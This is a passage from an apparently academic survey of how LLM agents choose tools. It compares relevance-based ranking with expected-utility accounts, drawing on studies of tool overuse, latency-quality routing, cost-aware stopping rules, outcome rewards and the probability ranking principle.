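Wu and colleagues treat each call as a sign that the model expects the tool to help, which assumes part of the expected-utility account. Their experiment can show that such expectations, if the models have them, are often wrong, but not that the models have them. The models' own reports only partly support this assumption. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said that it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying that it didn't.

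Experiments with limited budgets gave more direct evidence about costs. Models often exceeded an explicit limit on calls, and telling them about costs had uneven and sometimes counterproductive effects. Their calls also brought smaller gains than the best use of the same budget, though that comparison is harsh because Wu and colleagues kept the first K calls a model made, without asking it which tasks mattered most.

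They also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers usually predicted need better than the models' own reports did, but they did not predict utility reliably. Need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool will return. The unreliable utility predictions are awkward for the expected-utility account, because an agent choosing between two tools must predict what each will return.

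Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found a similar insensitivity in arithmetic problems. They classed each problem as easy or hard for a model by whether the model usually solved it without tools. For six commercial and other large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, access to tools lowered average accuracy on the easy problems from 93% to 86% and raised it on the hard ones from 16% to 46%. Yet the models made almost as many tool calls on easy problems (0.53 per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). Some of the change in accuracy is probably regression to the mean, because luck affected which problems were classed as easy or hard, but that doesn't explain why the models used tools about equally often on both.

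They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which often rewards a model only for a correct final answer. This amounts to setting C(t) to zero in the formula, so training does not discourage calls that are unnecessary but harmless. When Zeng and colleagues changed the reward to favour efficiency as well, tool calls fell by 67% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 61% in one with 32 billion, without a loss of accuracy. Models' insensitivity to C(t) may therefore result from how developers train them, and developers could presumably reduce it.

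The best evidence that models can weigh probabilities against stakes comes from choices about coding contracts rather than tools. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. For each contract, a model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An agent that cares only about average profit should accept whenever that chance is above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximizing expected utility given their own estimates, with some extra caution about losses. Their estimates were too high, which reduced their profits. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and earned more, while GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many contracts and roughly broke even.

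The result has two weaknesses. Asking for a probability alongside each decision may encourage the model to act on a number it would otherwise ignore. The consistency test looks for a cut-off that separates accepted contracts from declined ones, which is easy to find for a model that accepts nearly everything. Even so, these models seem able to act on probabilities and stakes when the prompt states both. They mostly did not do so in the tool experiments, where they often had to work out the benefits and costs themselves.

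### Choosing among providers of the same tool

While the research so far concerns whether to call a tool, *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) studies how to choose among equivalent tools. In its main example, an agent has decided to call `web_search`, and a separate program called a gateway sends the request to Tavily, Brave or DuckDuckGo. The three providers share one tool definition, so text matching cannot distinguish them, but they differ in quality, speed and price. If a gateway had always picked the best provider for each question, it could have raised F1 by 11.8% over the best single provider and cut costs by 37.5%.

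The gateway needs a way to trade quality against speed. The obvious one is to subtract a penalty for latency. Let Q be the expected quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, and let z be the provider's latency divided by a reference latency, which Chu and colleagues set at 1.5 seconds. The subtraction rule is:

score = α · Q − (1 − α) · z

where α is the weight on quality, and z counts as at most 1. Chu and colleagues propose a ratio instead:

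score = Q / (1 + z)

The ratio Q / (1 + z) measures quality per unit of time. If every call takes one fixed unit of time plus z units for the provider to respond, the gateway can make T / (1 + z) calls over a long period T. Each call yields quality Q, for a total of T · Q / (1 + z), so the provider with the highest ratio yields the most quality over the whole period.

The two rules differ most when a fast provider gives poor answers. Let provider 1 be better and provider 2 faster. Rearranging Q₁ / (1 + z₁) > Q₂ / (1 + z₂) shows that the ratio rule picks the better provider when:

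Q₁ − Q₂ > (z₁ − z₂) · Q₂ / (1 + z₂)

The subtraction rule picks it when:

Q₁ − Q₂ > (z₁ − z₂) · (1 − α) / α

Under both rules, the slower provider needs a larger advantage in quality when the gap in latency is larger. Under the ratio, the required advantage also depends on Q₂, the quality of the fast provider, because speed adds almost no value when the answers are nearly worthless. Subtraction assigns the same value to each second saved, regardless of the quality of the answer.

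Chu and colleagues give an example with α at 0.4. A fast provider has a quality of 0.1 and a relative latency of 0, while a slow one has a quality of 0.65 and a relative latency of 1. With subtraction, the fast provider scores 0.04 and the slow one −0.34, so the fast one is selected. With the ratio, they score 0.1 and 0.325, so the slow one is selected.

Subtraction can still be reasonable, but few users would accept the weight that an α of 0.4 gives to latency. At that setting, waiting for one extra reference latency cancels out 1.5 units of quality, which is more than a perfect answer is worth. For any fixed set of providers, the ratio rule makes the same choice as subtracting r(1 + z) from quality, where r is the best ratio available. In the example, r is 0.325, so the slow provider scores 0.65 − 0.65 = 0 and the fast one scores 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225. The ratio rule is therefore a form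 of expected utility that subtracts from each call's quality the quality that the gateway could have produced in the same time. This makes sense for a gateway with a queue of requests, but for one person waiting for one answer, it seems more natural to subtract the value that person places on the waiting time.

The gateway has to learn each provider's quality and speed. It predicts quality from the request's embedding, tracks recent latency, and occasionally tries providers whose performance is uncertain. A small language model grades the answers without needing correct ones for comparison. The grades and latencies form an outcome record, which for each request includes results only from the provider the gateway calls.

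Chu and colleagues tested the gateway on recorded answers, with simulated latencies that changed over time. The biggest gain came on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. The providers were a medium-sized model that answered 64% of the questions correctly, a small model that answered 52%, and a fast but unsuitable search service that answered 12%. A router that subtracted latency sent many questions to the search service and got 41% to 46% right, depending on the pattern of load. The ratio router got 58% to 63%. Always using the medium-sized model was slightly more accurate, but it took 1.24 seconds on average, compared with 0.65 for the ratio router.

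Much of the ratio's advantage disappears when the subtraction rule uses a sensible value of α. With α at 0.9 and the same ability to predict quality for each question, subtraction reached 58.9% on StrategyQA, against 59.8% for the ratio. On web search, subtraction had an F1 score of 0.581 and the ratio 0.583. The ratio's practical advantage may be that it needs little tuning, since halving or doubling the reference latency changed F1 by less than 0.3 points.

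The web search results also depend heavily on the simulated latencies. In Chu and colleagues' 270 live test calls, DuckDuckGo was the slowest of the three providers, averaging over two seconds in every condition, though they describe it as the fast, weak one. When they replayed latencies from those calls, the ratio router had an F1 of 0.582 and the simpler latency-aware router had 0.581. In a small live test on 30 questions, the ratio router did no better than always using Tavily. Measuring outcomes helps when providers differ in quality and the best one is not obvious in advance.

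### When several tools match equally well

The gateway illustrates the main argument for the expected-utility account. Two tools with the same definition have the same match score for every request, so relevance ranking cannot choose between them, and the choice depends on an irrelevant detail, such as their order in the list. But the user may have reason to prefer one for its success rate, speed or price. This is common in large catalogues, since nearly all the MCP tools that Tang and colleagues sorted had at least one alternative that does the same job.

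Exact ties are rare in a ranking by text, because almost any difference in wording changes the score a little. Among near-duplicate tools, the top one may therefore rank first only because of its phrasing. A slightly higher cosine is hardly a reason to expect a better result. In the Apple study, good and bad matches had almost the same average cosine.

Expected utility can also explain why relevance ranking works as well as it does. A tool that matches a request poorly usually has a very low chance of success, as when a weather tool is used to send an email. The match score is therefore one piece of evidence about P(o | t, q), which is why some systems combine it with outcome records. The score alone is enough for most choices between tools that do different jobs, but it rarely settles which of several tools for the same job to use.

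The standard reply is that a good rule for choosing tools need not describe how agents choose them. Chu and colleagues' gateway ranks providers by measured outcomes because its designers programmed it to. A language model given only tool definitions cannot respond to failure rates it has not been shown. The user may be worse off, which is a reason to give the agent better information, but this does not show that the agent already uses that information.

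Supporters can instead make the weaker claim that agents behave as if they maximized expected utility, whether or not they calculate it. This claim has content only if it implies that agents' choices change when probabilities, values or costs change. Researchers must also fix the utilities before seeing the choices, because utilities set afterwards can make almost any behaviour look rational. The nearly constant call rates that Zeng and colleagues found are evidence against the claim for decisions about whether to call a tool, though the coding contracts give it some support. These experiments don't directly test the claim for choices among equivalent tools, because none of them changed one tool's price or failure rate while a language model chose between the tools.

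## Designs that shortlist by relevance and decide by outcome

Developers don't have to choose between the two accounts when they build an agent. A third position uses both: a text search first cuts the catalogue down to a few plausible tools, and an estimate of outcomes then decides among them, or decides how many of them to use. In its simplest form:

choose the tool t in shortlist(q) with the highest EU(t | q)

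These designs filter by relevance before comparing outcomes mostly for practical reasons. A system can quickly compare a request with thousands of stored embeddings, but it can learn how a tool performs only by calling it. Most tools in a large catalogue will therefore have few recorded outcomes or none. The relevance step also rules out reliable tools that do a different job. The main weakness is that the system can't choose a tool the search has left out, even if that tool has a good record.

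These systems differ considerably in what they count as an outcome, and some use no outcome records.

### Ranking servers by fit, delay and failure

Yu, Tang and colleagues, in *Clearing MCP Navigation Fog with Economics-Aware Hierarchical Tool Routing*, describe a router called EHRR that sits between a language model and a set of MCP servers. When the model needs a tool, it writes a short description of the function it wants. EHRR compares this with a text profile of each server. Like Chu and colleagues' gateway, it also keeps running records of performance: how long calls take, how often they succeed, and how often a server fails after agreeing to do a job. It then scores each server:

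server score = similarity − 0.1 × expected time to success

expected time to success = time per attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

The second line treats unreliability as delay. If attempts are independent, a server that works half the time needs two attempts on average, so its expected time is twice that of a single attempt. In the paper's example, one server has a similarity of 0.85 and an expected time of 3.33 seconds, and another has a similarity of 0.75 and an expected time of 1.78 seconds. The better match scores 0.517 and the more dependable server scores 0.572, so EHRR ranks the more dependable server higher.

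EHRR keeps the five best servers, removes those that cost too much, and scores the tools on the rest in a similar way, with price added to the time. The language model then chooses from the top three tools as it normally would, although it may see details such as prices. This partly reverses the simple form above, because outcome records shape the shortlist.

EHRR's formula has an oddly large penalty for unreliable servers and an oddly small one for price. It lowers a server's success rate by one standard deviation of the individual results, and this penalty does not shrink as evidence accumulates. A server that works 80% of the time therefore counts as working about 40% of the time, and one that works 50% of the time counts as almost never working. For price, the settings treat one dollar as equal to one second, so a charge of two cents lowers a tool's score by only 0.005.

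Price therefore matters mainly through the step that removes expensive servers. EHRR offers each of the five servers a price per call, and a server accepts if the offer covers its costs. A server gains nothing by answering falsely, because its answer can't change the offer. But the offer rises with the expected time to success, and under the paper's settings this time accounts for most of the offer. In the example, the slow, unreliable server is offered 3.5 cents and the better one 2.5 cents, whereas a buyer who maximized expected utility would normally pay less for worse service. The worse server is removed only because its asking price of 5 cents is higher than its offer.

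Yu and colleagues tested EHRR on 95 tasks with 81 servers and 810 tools. It completed 48% of the tasks with Qwen-Plus and 62% with Claude Sonnet 4. A relevance search over the same servers completed about 23% and 26%. Part of the gap may come from better queries, because the relevance search used the user's whole request while EHRR used the model's description of each sub-task.

A fairer test removed one part of EHRR at a time. Without the records of success and latency, the share of labelled tools among the top three fell from 53% to 38%. Without the price step, task success fell from 37.7% to 31.0%, and without the separate server stage it fell to 24.1%. This suggests that the records help, but the results have weaknesses. The full system's 37.7% is well below both main results. Yu and colleagues also generated the prices at random within realistic ranges and used a language model to judge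 success.

Each new result has a weight of 15% in a tool's running average, so the average is about as steady as a simple average of the last 12 calls. With 95 tasks spread over 810 tools, most tools probably had far fewer than 12 calls, so their scores would have depended heavily on their starting values. Server records build up faster because they combine results from all the tools on a server.

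### Deciding how many tools to provide

A ranking puts tools in order but doesn't say where to stop. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, built a method called CAM-DF for this decision. It takes a ranked list of tools with a relevance score and a cost for each. It goes down the list and decides after each tool whether to stop, and the agent receives everything above the stopping point. The payoff of a set of tools is:

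payoff = (1 if the set contains every required tool, otherwise 0) − λ × total cost

Here λ sets how much a unit of cost matters compared with completing the task. During training, where the required tools are known, Feng and colleagues compute a gap at each point in the list:

gap = payoff from stopping here − best payoff from any later stopping point

If the gap is zero or positive, the right decision is to stop. Its size is the payoff that the wrong decision would lose.

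Suppose a task requires the first and third tools, each tool has a cost of 1, and λ is 0.12. Stopping after the first tool gives −0.12, while stopping after the third gives 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the gap at the first tool is −0.76. A fourth tool would lower the payoff to 0.52, so the gap at the third tool is +0.12. Stopping after the first tool therefore loses about six times as much payoff as adding a fourth. CAM-DF trains a simple classifier to predict the right decision and weights each mistake by the size of the gap. In use, the classifier's only inputs are the scores, the costs, λ and its position in the list.

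If the agent will add at most one more tool, it should do so when the chance that this tool completes the set is at least λ times the tool's cost. The right decision can therefore differ between two sets that are equally likely to be complete already, so an accurate estimate of that likelihood is not enough to make the decision.

Feng and colleagues also prove that a rule based only on relevance scores can fail when costs differ. In a simplified model where each tool adds its own separate value, suppose tool A is worth 0.6 and costs 4, tool B is worth 0.4 and costs 1, and costs are weighted by λ = 0.2. A's weighted cost is 0.8, which exceeds its value, and B's is only 0.2, so the best choice is B alone. But any cut-off on value that admits B also admits A. CAM-DF can't choose B alone either, because it has to take tools in ranked order. Its best payoff is 0, compared with 0.2 for B alone.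 The proof is a good argument for considering costs, but it also counts against stopping rules that cannot skip a tool.

The tests covered 1,343 tasks in five domains. The table shows average payoffs with unequal costs and λ at 0.12, and gives the number of tasks in brackets. For MCP-Atlas, Feng and colleagues used a simpler version of CAM-DF and gave partial credit for incomplete sets.

| Rule | Retail (67) | MCP-Atlas (495) | WorkBench (639) | Telecom (114) | Airline (28) |
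|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tools for every task | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.593 | −0.006 | 0.484 |
| Cut-off on relevance score | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.626 | −0.157 | 0.488 |
| Cut-off on score divided by cost | 0.293 | 0.216 | 0.644 | −0.066 | 0.507 |
| CAM-DF | 0.331 | 0.226 | 0.660 | −0.001 | 0.483 |
| Best possible stopping point | 0.450 | 0.337 | 0.772 | 0.154 | 0.727 |

CAM-DF has the highest average payoff of the usable rules in four domains, but dividing the relevance score by the cost does nearly as well on MCP-Atlas and WorkBench. On Retail, its lead over the two cut-off rules could be due to chance. On Telecom, its average payoff is slightly below zero, which is no better than giving the agent no tools. Its advantage is clearer when costs matter more. On Retail, with λ at 0.20 and a wider spread of costs, it beats four rules that need no training by 0.10 to 0.21.

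The first term of the payoff measures only whether the set contains the labelled tools, so it counts a labelled tool that is out of service but not a working substitute. Feng and colleagues checked that the labels matter in practice. In live Retail runs, agents with exactly the required tools completed 67% of tasks, and removing one of those tools cut this to 24%. But CAM-DF's inputs include no success rates or error records, and it fixes the set before any tool runs, so a failed call can't change its decision. CAM-DF weighs costs, as the expected-utility account does, but its estimate of success still rests largely on relevance scores.

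### Deciding whether to run the agent at all

*From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses actual results in a system called RADEG. The system deals mainly with skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, code and other files that an agent can load for a task. As with tools, a search finds a relevant bundle of skills in a library. RADEG then predicts the probability that running the agent with that bundle will earn any reward from an automatic test of the result. If the probability is below 50%, the agent doesn't run.

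He and colleagues first checked whether relevance scores could make this prediction. They retrieved eight skills for each of 72 tasks, then made three more versions of each bundle by removing the top-ranked skill, adding an irrelevant one, or replacing one with a similar skill. This gave 288 runs, of which 94 earned some reward. They measured each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the relevance scores gave 0.435, within the range expected by chance. Removing the top-ranked skill did no obvious harm, since 25 tasks earned some reward without it and 23 with it.

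This is weaker evidence against relevance than it may appear. The AUROC compares runs from different tasks, and an agent can fail a hard task even with very relevant skills. The result shows that a match score poorly predicts whether an agent will finish a job, but it doesn't show that the score ranks the candidates for one job badly. He and colleagues also ran each bundle only once, so some of the differences between versions of a bundle could be due to chance.

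RADEG makes its prediction from the embedding of the request, the average embedding of the skills, and a few details from the search. A small neural network learns from past runs, and its final layer adjusts after each new result. RADEG reached an AUROC of 0.717 on tasks it had not seen in training. It skipped 68% of the runs and kept 61% of the reward, while a random rule that skipped 71% kept 30%.

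Most of this success depends on adjusting to new results. Without the adjustments, the AUROC was 0.517, little better than guessing. The test also gave RADEG the results of runs it would have skipped, which a real system would not have. In a separate analysis where RADEG learned only from the runs it allowed, the AUROC was 0.557. Occasionally running a task that RADEG would have skipped improved its predictions, but every such run has a cost.

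The test stream contained four versions of each task, and these usually earned the same reward, so one version's result strongly suggests the others'. RADEG may therefore have learned more about which tasks the agent can do than about which skills help.

He and colleagues also tested RADEG on three benchmarks with tools instead of skills. For each task, they gave the agent always the same number of tools, which were relevant, mixed or irrelevant. The agent succeeded on 50 of 60 tasks with relevant tools, 16 of 60 with the mixture and 11 of 60 with irrelevant tools. RADEG's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark. Because the sets of tools differed in relevance by design, a system that only matched text well could probably have done the same, so the test can't show that RADEG learned anything about tools beyond how well they fit the request.

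### Rewards for finding a tool and rewards for a correct answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. What the model can learn about outcomes depends on what the reward measures. A retrieval reward measures whether the model found the tools that a dataset labels as correct, while an outcome reward measures what happened when the model used the tools.

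*ToolOmni* has one of each. When the model searches for tools, it earns:

retrieval reward = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × found × kept

When it runs them, it earns:

execution reward = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × correct

In both formulas, format is 1 if the model follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. In the first, found is the share of the labelled tools that its searches return, and kept is the share of those that it includes in its final selection. In the second, correct is 1 if another language model judges the final answer to be right.

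Suppose a task has two labelled tools. A model that finds and keeps both earns a retrieval reward of 1.0. If it finds both but keeps only one, it earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.6. These rewards would be the same if one of the tools crashed on every call, because the formula doesn't depend on running the tools. An equally good substitute without a label would earn no credit. The execution reward ignores the labels but falls if a crash leads to a wrong answer. It still leaves out costs, the omission that Zeng and colleagues blamed for unnecessary tool use.

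The execution reward could in principle teach the model which tools work, but ToolOmni's training limits this. The model makes five attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the five, separately for searching and for running tools. An attempt moves on to running tools only if its search found all the labelled tools. Removing this filter cut the share of tasks solved in one test from 52.5% to 38.5%, apparently because the model was then learning from tasks it lacked the tools to solve. But with the filter, the execution reward never covers a case where the search missed a labelled tool and found a better alternative.

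The execution reward can teach the model to choose among the selected tools, fill in their parameters and recover from errors. In one of the paper's examples, a tool called `Users` returns an error about missing parameters, and the model switches to `User by id`. The two phases train the same model, so some of this learning could carry over to its searches, but none of the published tests isolates this effect. The call results came from logs of past calls or, where no log existed, from a simulator that imitates real services, including their errors, so the reward did not reflect a service's current reliability.

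*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with retrieval rewards alone. A search earns credit when it finds a labelled tool for the first time, and the credit is larger if the model's other attempts missed that tool. If only one of five attempts finds the tool, the search that found it gets a training signal of about 2. If four find it, each gets about 0.5, and if all five do, none gets any. Once the model has found every labelled tool, it earns a further reward only if its final selection matches the labelled set exactly. For the first 30% of the training data, each search covers a single category, such as finance or sports, so the model has to distinguish between similar tools.

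Dai and colleagues scored the selections by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that are correct with the share of correct tools that are chosen. On a catalogue of about 16,000 APIs, training raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.10 to 0.51 and that of a newer 4-billion-parameter model from 0.41 to 0.53. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 without this training.

The trained models then selected tools in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps not used in training, and a separate agent carried out the tasks with those tools. The share of tasks completed rose from 13% to 33% with the larger model's selections and from 15% to 37% with the smaller one's. Neither model had ever received a reward for a completed task. Higher task success therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to evaluate outcomes, because better matching can also produce it.

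### A new tool with a good description and a poor record

The designs make different predictions about a tool that looks better than it is, such as a new weather tool whose description fits the request better than any rival's but which fails on most calls.

EHRR should quickly move a new tool down the ranking if it keeps failing. Suppose the new tool's similarity is 0.90 and a dependable tool's is 0.80, both take one second per attempt, and both start with a recorded success rate of 90%. With EHRR's settings, the new tool initially scores 0.622 and the dependable one 0.522. Two failures in a row reduce the new tool's recorded success rate to 65% and its score to 0.515, just below the dependable tool's. But the new tool could still be among the three that EHRR passes to the language model, and a model that chose by description alone might pick it.

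CAM-DF would probably include the new tool, since its relevance score is high and the failures don't affect its cost. RADEG would lower its estimates for the tool after some failures, but because it identifies tools only by the embeddings of their texts, it would also lower its estimates for a reliable tool with a very similar description. ToolSearcher and ToolOmni would most likely select the new tool, because their training is over and the prompt doesn't include the tool's failure rate.

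That last prediction can't be used to tell whether outcome training has taught a model to evaluate outcomes, because a model that weighs probable results and one that has only become better at matching would both choose the tool if they saw only its description. They should behave differently once the prompt includes the tool's record. The model that weighs results should switch to the rival when the failure rate is high enough, and switch back if the figures are reversed while the descriptions stay the same, whereas the matching model should respond little or not at all. Researchers could run a similar test within a task by making a tool fail for no stated reason and seeing whether the model tries another. ToolOmni's switch to `User by id` is only weak evidence of this kind, since the error message described the problem and a careful reader of the definitions could have found the solution.

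For now, better matching and better handling of calls seem to explain more of the gains. ToolOmni solved 56% of test tasks in categories absent from its training, about the same as its 54% overall. It had no experience of those tools' results, so what it learned must apply to tools in general. A model could perhaps also learn that certain kinds of description, such as those with vague parameters, tend to go with failed calls. This would be an estimate of outcomes, though based on text. RADEG's score of 0.517 without new results suggests that such estimates are hard to learn, although it had only about 200 runs to learn from. They would also help little with the weather tool, whose description contains no warning.

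Further training on the tool's actual failures could teach a model to avoid it by name. But the model would keep avoiding the tool after the developer repaired it, while a router such as EHRR could raise the tool's score after the next successful call.

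## When the two accounts predict the same choice

The two accounts agree about most tools, though they conflict over a tool with a good description and a poor record. A result from research on document search, the probability ranking principle, explains why they usually agree. According to this principle, a search system serves its user best when it lists documents in order of their probability of being relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval), showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. If we replace documents with tools and relevance with success, the same reasoning shows when ranking by text and ranking by expected utility agree.

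### From expected utility to a match score

Suppose that success is all or nothing, so a call either does the job or fails, and a failure is worth 0. If p(t) is the tool's chance of success and V(t) is what its success is worth, the sum over outcomes in the expected-utility formula shrinks to one term:

EU(t | q) = p(t) · V(t) − C(t)

If every success is also worth the same amount V, and every call costs the same amount C, this becomes:

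EU(t | q) = p(t) · V − C

Only the chance of success, p(t), now differs between tools, so ranking them by expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by p(t). If we also assume that the match score, s(q, d), rises with p(t), ranking by match score gives that order too.

Failures can do harm without upsetting this result, provided that every tool's failure does the same harm. *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008) gives the rule for documents, where C₀ is the cost of retrieving an irrelevant document and C₁ is the cost of missing a relevant one. The system should next retrieve the document with the lowest value of:

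C₀ · (1 − p) − C₁ · p

This equals C₀ − (C₀ + C₁) · p, so the document with the highest p has the lowest value, whatever the two costs are.

The match score doesn't have to be a probability. Robertson (2007) points out in *On score distributions and relevance* that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the ranking unchanged. A cosine of 0.82 could go with a 30% or a 95% chance of success. Robertson also argues that in a good search system, the probability of relevance should rise with the score. If higher-scoring results in some range were less often relevant than lower-scoring ones, shuffling that part of the list would improve the system, and reordering it properly would improve it more.

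That argument concerns averages over many results at each score, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular tool with a score of 0.82 is more likely to work than another with 0.80. The two accounts agree for an agent that has only the scores, because it can't do better than the averages. If the agent also has a record of outcomes, its probabilities may put the same two tools in the opposite order.

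The two accounts agree on which tool to choose, but not on whether the agent should call a tool at all. A call is worth making only if p · V > C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success and C is the cost of the call. The chance of success must therefore be greater than C/V. When a call costs 1 and success is worth 10, the cut-off is 10%, and the agent can't tell from a cosine similarity whether a tool is above it. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter in van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook, derives the equivalent cut-off for documents. When correct decisions cost nothing, it is C₀/(C₀ + C₁), where C₀ is the cost of retrieving an irrelevant document and C₁ is the cost of missing a relevant one. Changing the stakes moves the cut-off up or down the list but doesn't change the order.

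### Calibration and two other conditions

Gordon and Lenk (1991), in *A utility theoretic examination of the probability ranking principle in information retrieval*, proved that choosing the documents most likely to be relevant maximizes the user's utility from relevant documents if the probabilities are well calibrated, the system is certain of them, and the user judges each document independently of the others. Gordon and Lenk (1992), in *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?*, showed that the ranking can yield less than the maximum expected utility when one of these conditions fails.

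An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the calls it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. When values and costs are equal, a poorly calibrated agent can still rank tools correctly, because probabilities that are all too high may still be in the right order. When costs differ, the right order isn't enough. Suppose success is worth 10, and two tools have true chances of 60% and 80% and cost 1 and 2. Their expected utilities are 5 and 6, so the second tool is better. An agent that puts the chances at 70% and 75% ranks the tools' reliability correctly, but it calculates expected utilities of 6 and 5.5 and picks the wrong one. Barkan and colleagues found that models overestimate their own success, which suggests that such errors could be common.

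Certainty about the probabilities matters less for one call than for many. A tool that worked on 9 of 10 calls and one that worked on 900 of 1,000 both have an estimated success rate of 90%, and for a single call, the formula uses only that estimate. Over many calls, the less familiar tool is more worth trying, because it may prove much better than its estimate, and the agent can drop it if it proves worse. Chu and colleagues' gateway occasionally tries uncertain providers for this reason.

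### Three tools in two orders

In this invented example, three tools can do the same job:

| Tool | Match score | Chance of success | Cost | Expected utility if success is worth 10 | Expected utility if success is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1 | 6 | 69 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 85 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 2 | 7.5 | 93 |

Relevance ranks the tools A, C, B. Expected utility ranks them B, A, C when success is worth 10, and B, C, A, the reverse of the relevance order, when success is worth 100.

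Two of the assumptions fail here, because the costs differ and the match score falls as the chance of success rises. At a value of 100, the costs hardly matter, so the order follows the chances of success. At a value of 10, tool C ranks last because its cost is more than half of its expected benefit.

The two accounts can still predict the same choice. B has a higher expected utility than A only when 0.95V − 2 > 0.70V − 1, that is, when V > 4. If success is worth 3, A has an expected utility of 1.1, B has 0.85 and C has −2.3, so both accounts predict that the agent will call A. They differ on second place, but that doesn't affect an agent that makes only one call. The accounts therefore match more easily on the first choice than on the whole order.

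The best choice changes again if the agent can try a second tool when the first fails. Suppose that success is worth 10, the agent can see when a call fails, and the tools fail independently. Calling A and then, if it fails, B has an expected utility of 6 + 0.30 × 7.5 = 8.25. Calling B first and then, if it fails, A has an expected utility of 7.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.8, so the best plan starts with A even though B is the best single call.

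When every success is worth the same, an agent that keeps trying until something works should try tools in order of C(t)/p(t), lowest first. This ratio is a tool's average cost per success. It is 1.43 for A, 2.11 for B and 5.56 for C. EHRR uses the same ratio for time. The order stays A, B, C when success is worth 100, because V doesn't appear in the ratio. But if A fails by returning a wrong answer that nobody notices, the agent won't try again, and B is the better first call. An observer who saw the agent start with A couldn't tell whether it had chosen A by text match or planned for a second attempt.

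### How the assumptions fail for tools

Success is often partial. A search tool may find three of the five facts a question needs. Successes also differ in value. A flight search that covers every airline is worth more than one that covers a single airline, even if both always return an answer. Tools can also differ in price and speed, as the web search providers in Chu and colleagues' study did.

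The match score depends on how the developer described the tool, and the Apple study suggests that small differences in cosine similarity may mean nothing. Providers write their own descriptions, so they can raise a tool's score by rewriting its description without improving the tool. Web publishers can do the same with their pages, and Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2015) argue in *The Probability Ranking Principle is Not Optimal in Adversarial Retrieval Settings* that the probability ranking principle then no longer guarantees an optimal ranking.

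Robertson thought the main difficulty was that each document is treated on its own. Van Rijsbergen's chapter quotes an objection by Goffman that reading one relevant document can raise or lower the value of the rest. One tool can likewise raise or lower the value of another.

One tool lowers the value of another when either can do the job. Suppose a shortlist has room for two weather tools. X and Y each work 90% of the time, but both depend on the same weather service, so they fail together. Z uses a different service and works 80% of the time. Ranking by chance of success picks X and Y, which give the agent a 90% chance of a forecast. X and Z give it 98%, since both fail only 2% of the time. If X and Y failed independently, they would be the better pair, at 99%. Ranking picks the worse pair here because X and Y share a service, and this could happen even if the probabilities were perfectly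 calibrated.

Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, studied this problem in document search, for users who need only one relevant result. A search for "Trojan horse" could be about malware or the ancient war. Ranking by probability may fill the first page with the more likely meaning, leaving nothing for users who wanted the other. Chen and Karger's method chooses each document as if all those above it were irrelevant, so it tends to move on to another meaning. In tests on standard collections of queries, it found at least one relevant document more often than ranking by probability did. The method only approximates the best possible list, because finding that list would take too much computing.

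The same method could help a tool search avoid a shortlist of near-duplicates. But the system would need to know which tools were likely to fail together, and tool definitions rarely mention the service each tool relies on.

Other tools are useful only together, and both accounts can fail to select them. Finding the distance between two national parks, for example, may take two coordinate lookups and a calculation. Suppose the answer adds 10 units of utility and each call subtracts 1. Neither the lookup tool nor the calculator can produce the answer alone, so each has an expected utility of −1 and, by the formula, the agent should call neither. If the three calls together produce the answer 90% of the time, the whole plan has an expected utility of 9 − 3 = 6. Ranking by relevance can miss both tools because the request mentions neither step.

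Expected utility can handle this case if the agent compares whole plans, or if it counts what a call makes possible later as part of the call's value. Both are much harder than scoring tools one at a time. A catalogue of 1,000 tools contains nearly half a million pairs and about 166 million sets of three, even ignoring the order of calls. A relevance search can handle the case by using links between tools, as SING does, or by letting the model search for each step separately, but both methods require more than comparing the request with one definition.

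### Why a list of choices cannot settle the question

Even where a different tool is best under each account, it may be impossible to tell from an agent's choices which account it follows. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

Agents don't always choose the same tool for the same request, so a model of their choices has to give probabilities. The usual way to turn match scores into probabilities is the softmax function:

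P(choose t) = exp(s(q, d)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d′)/τ)

The sum runs over the definitions d′ of all the available tools. The number τ controls how strongly the agent favours higher scores. With τ at 0.02, the agent in the example chooses tool A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%.

Economists reach the same formula from a different starting point. In a random-utility model, an agent gives each option a utility u plus a random amount, and takes the option with the highest total. The random amount covers everything that the observer can't see. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use the most common version, called the logit model, in which the random amounts follow a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. For tools, it gives:

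P(choose t) = exp(u(t)/β) / Σ exp(u(t′)/β)

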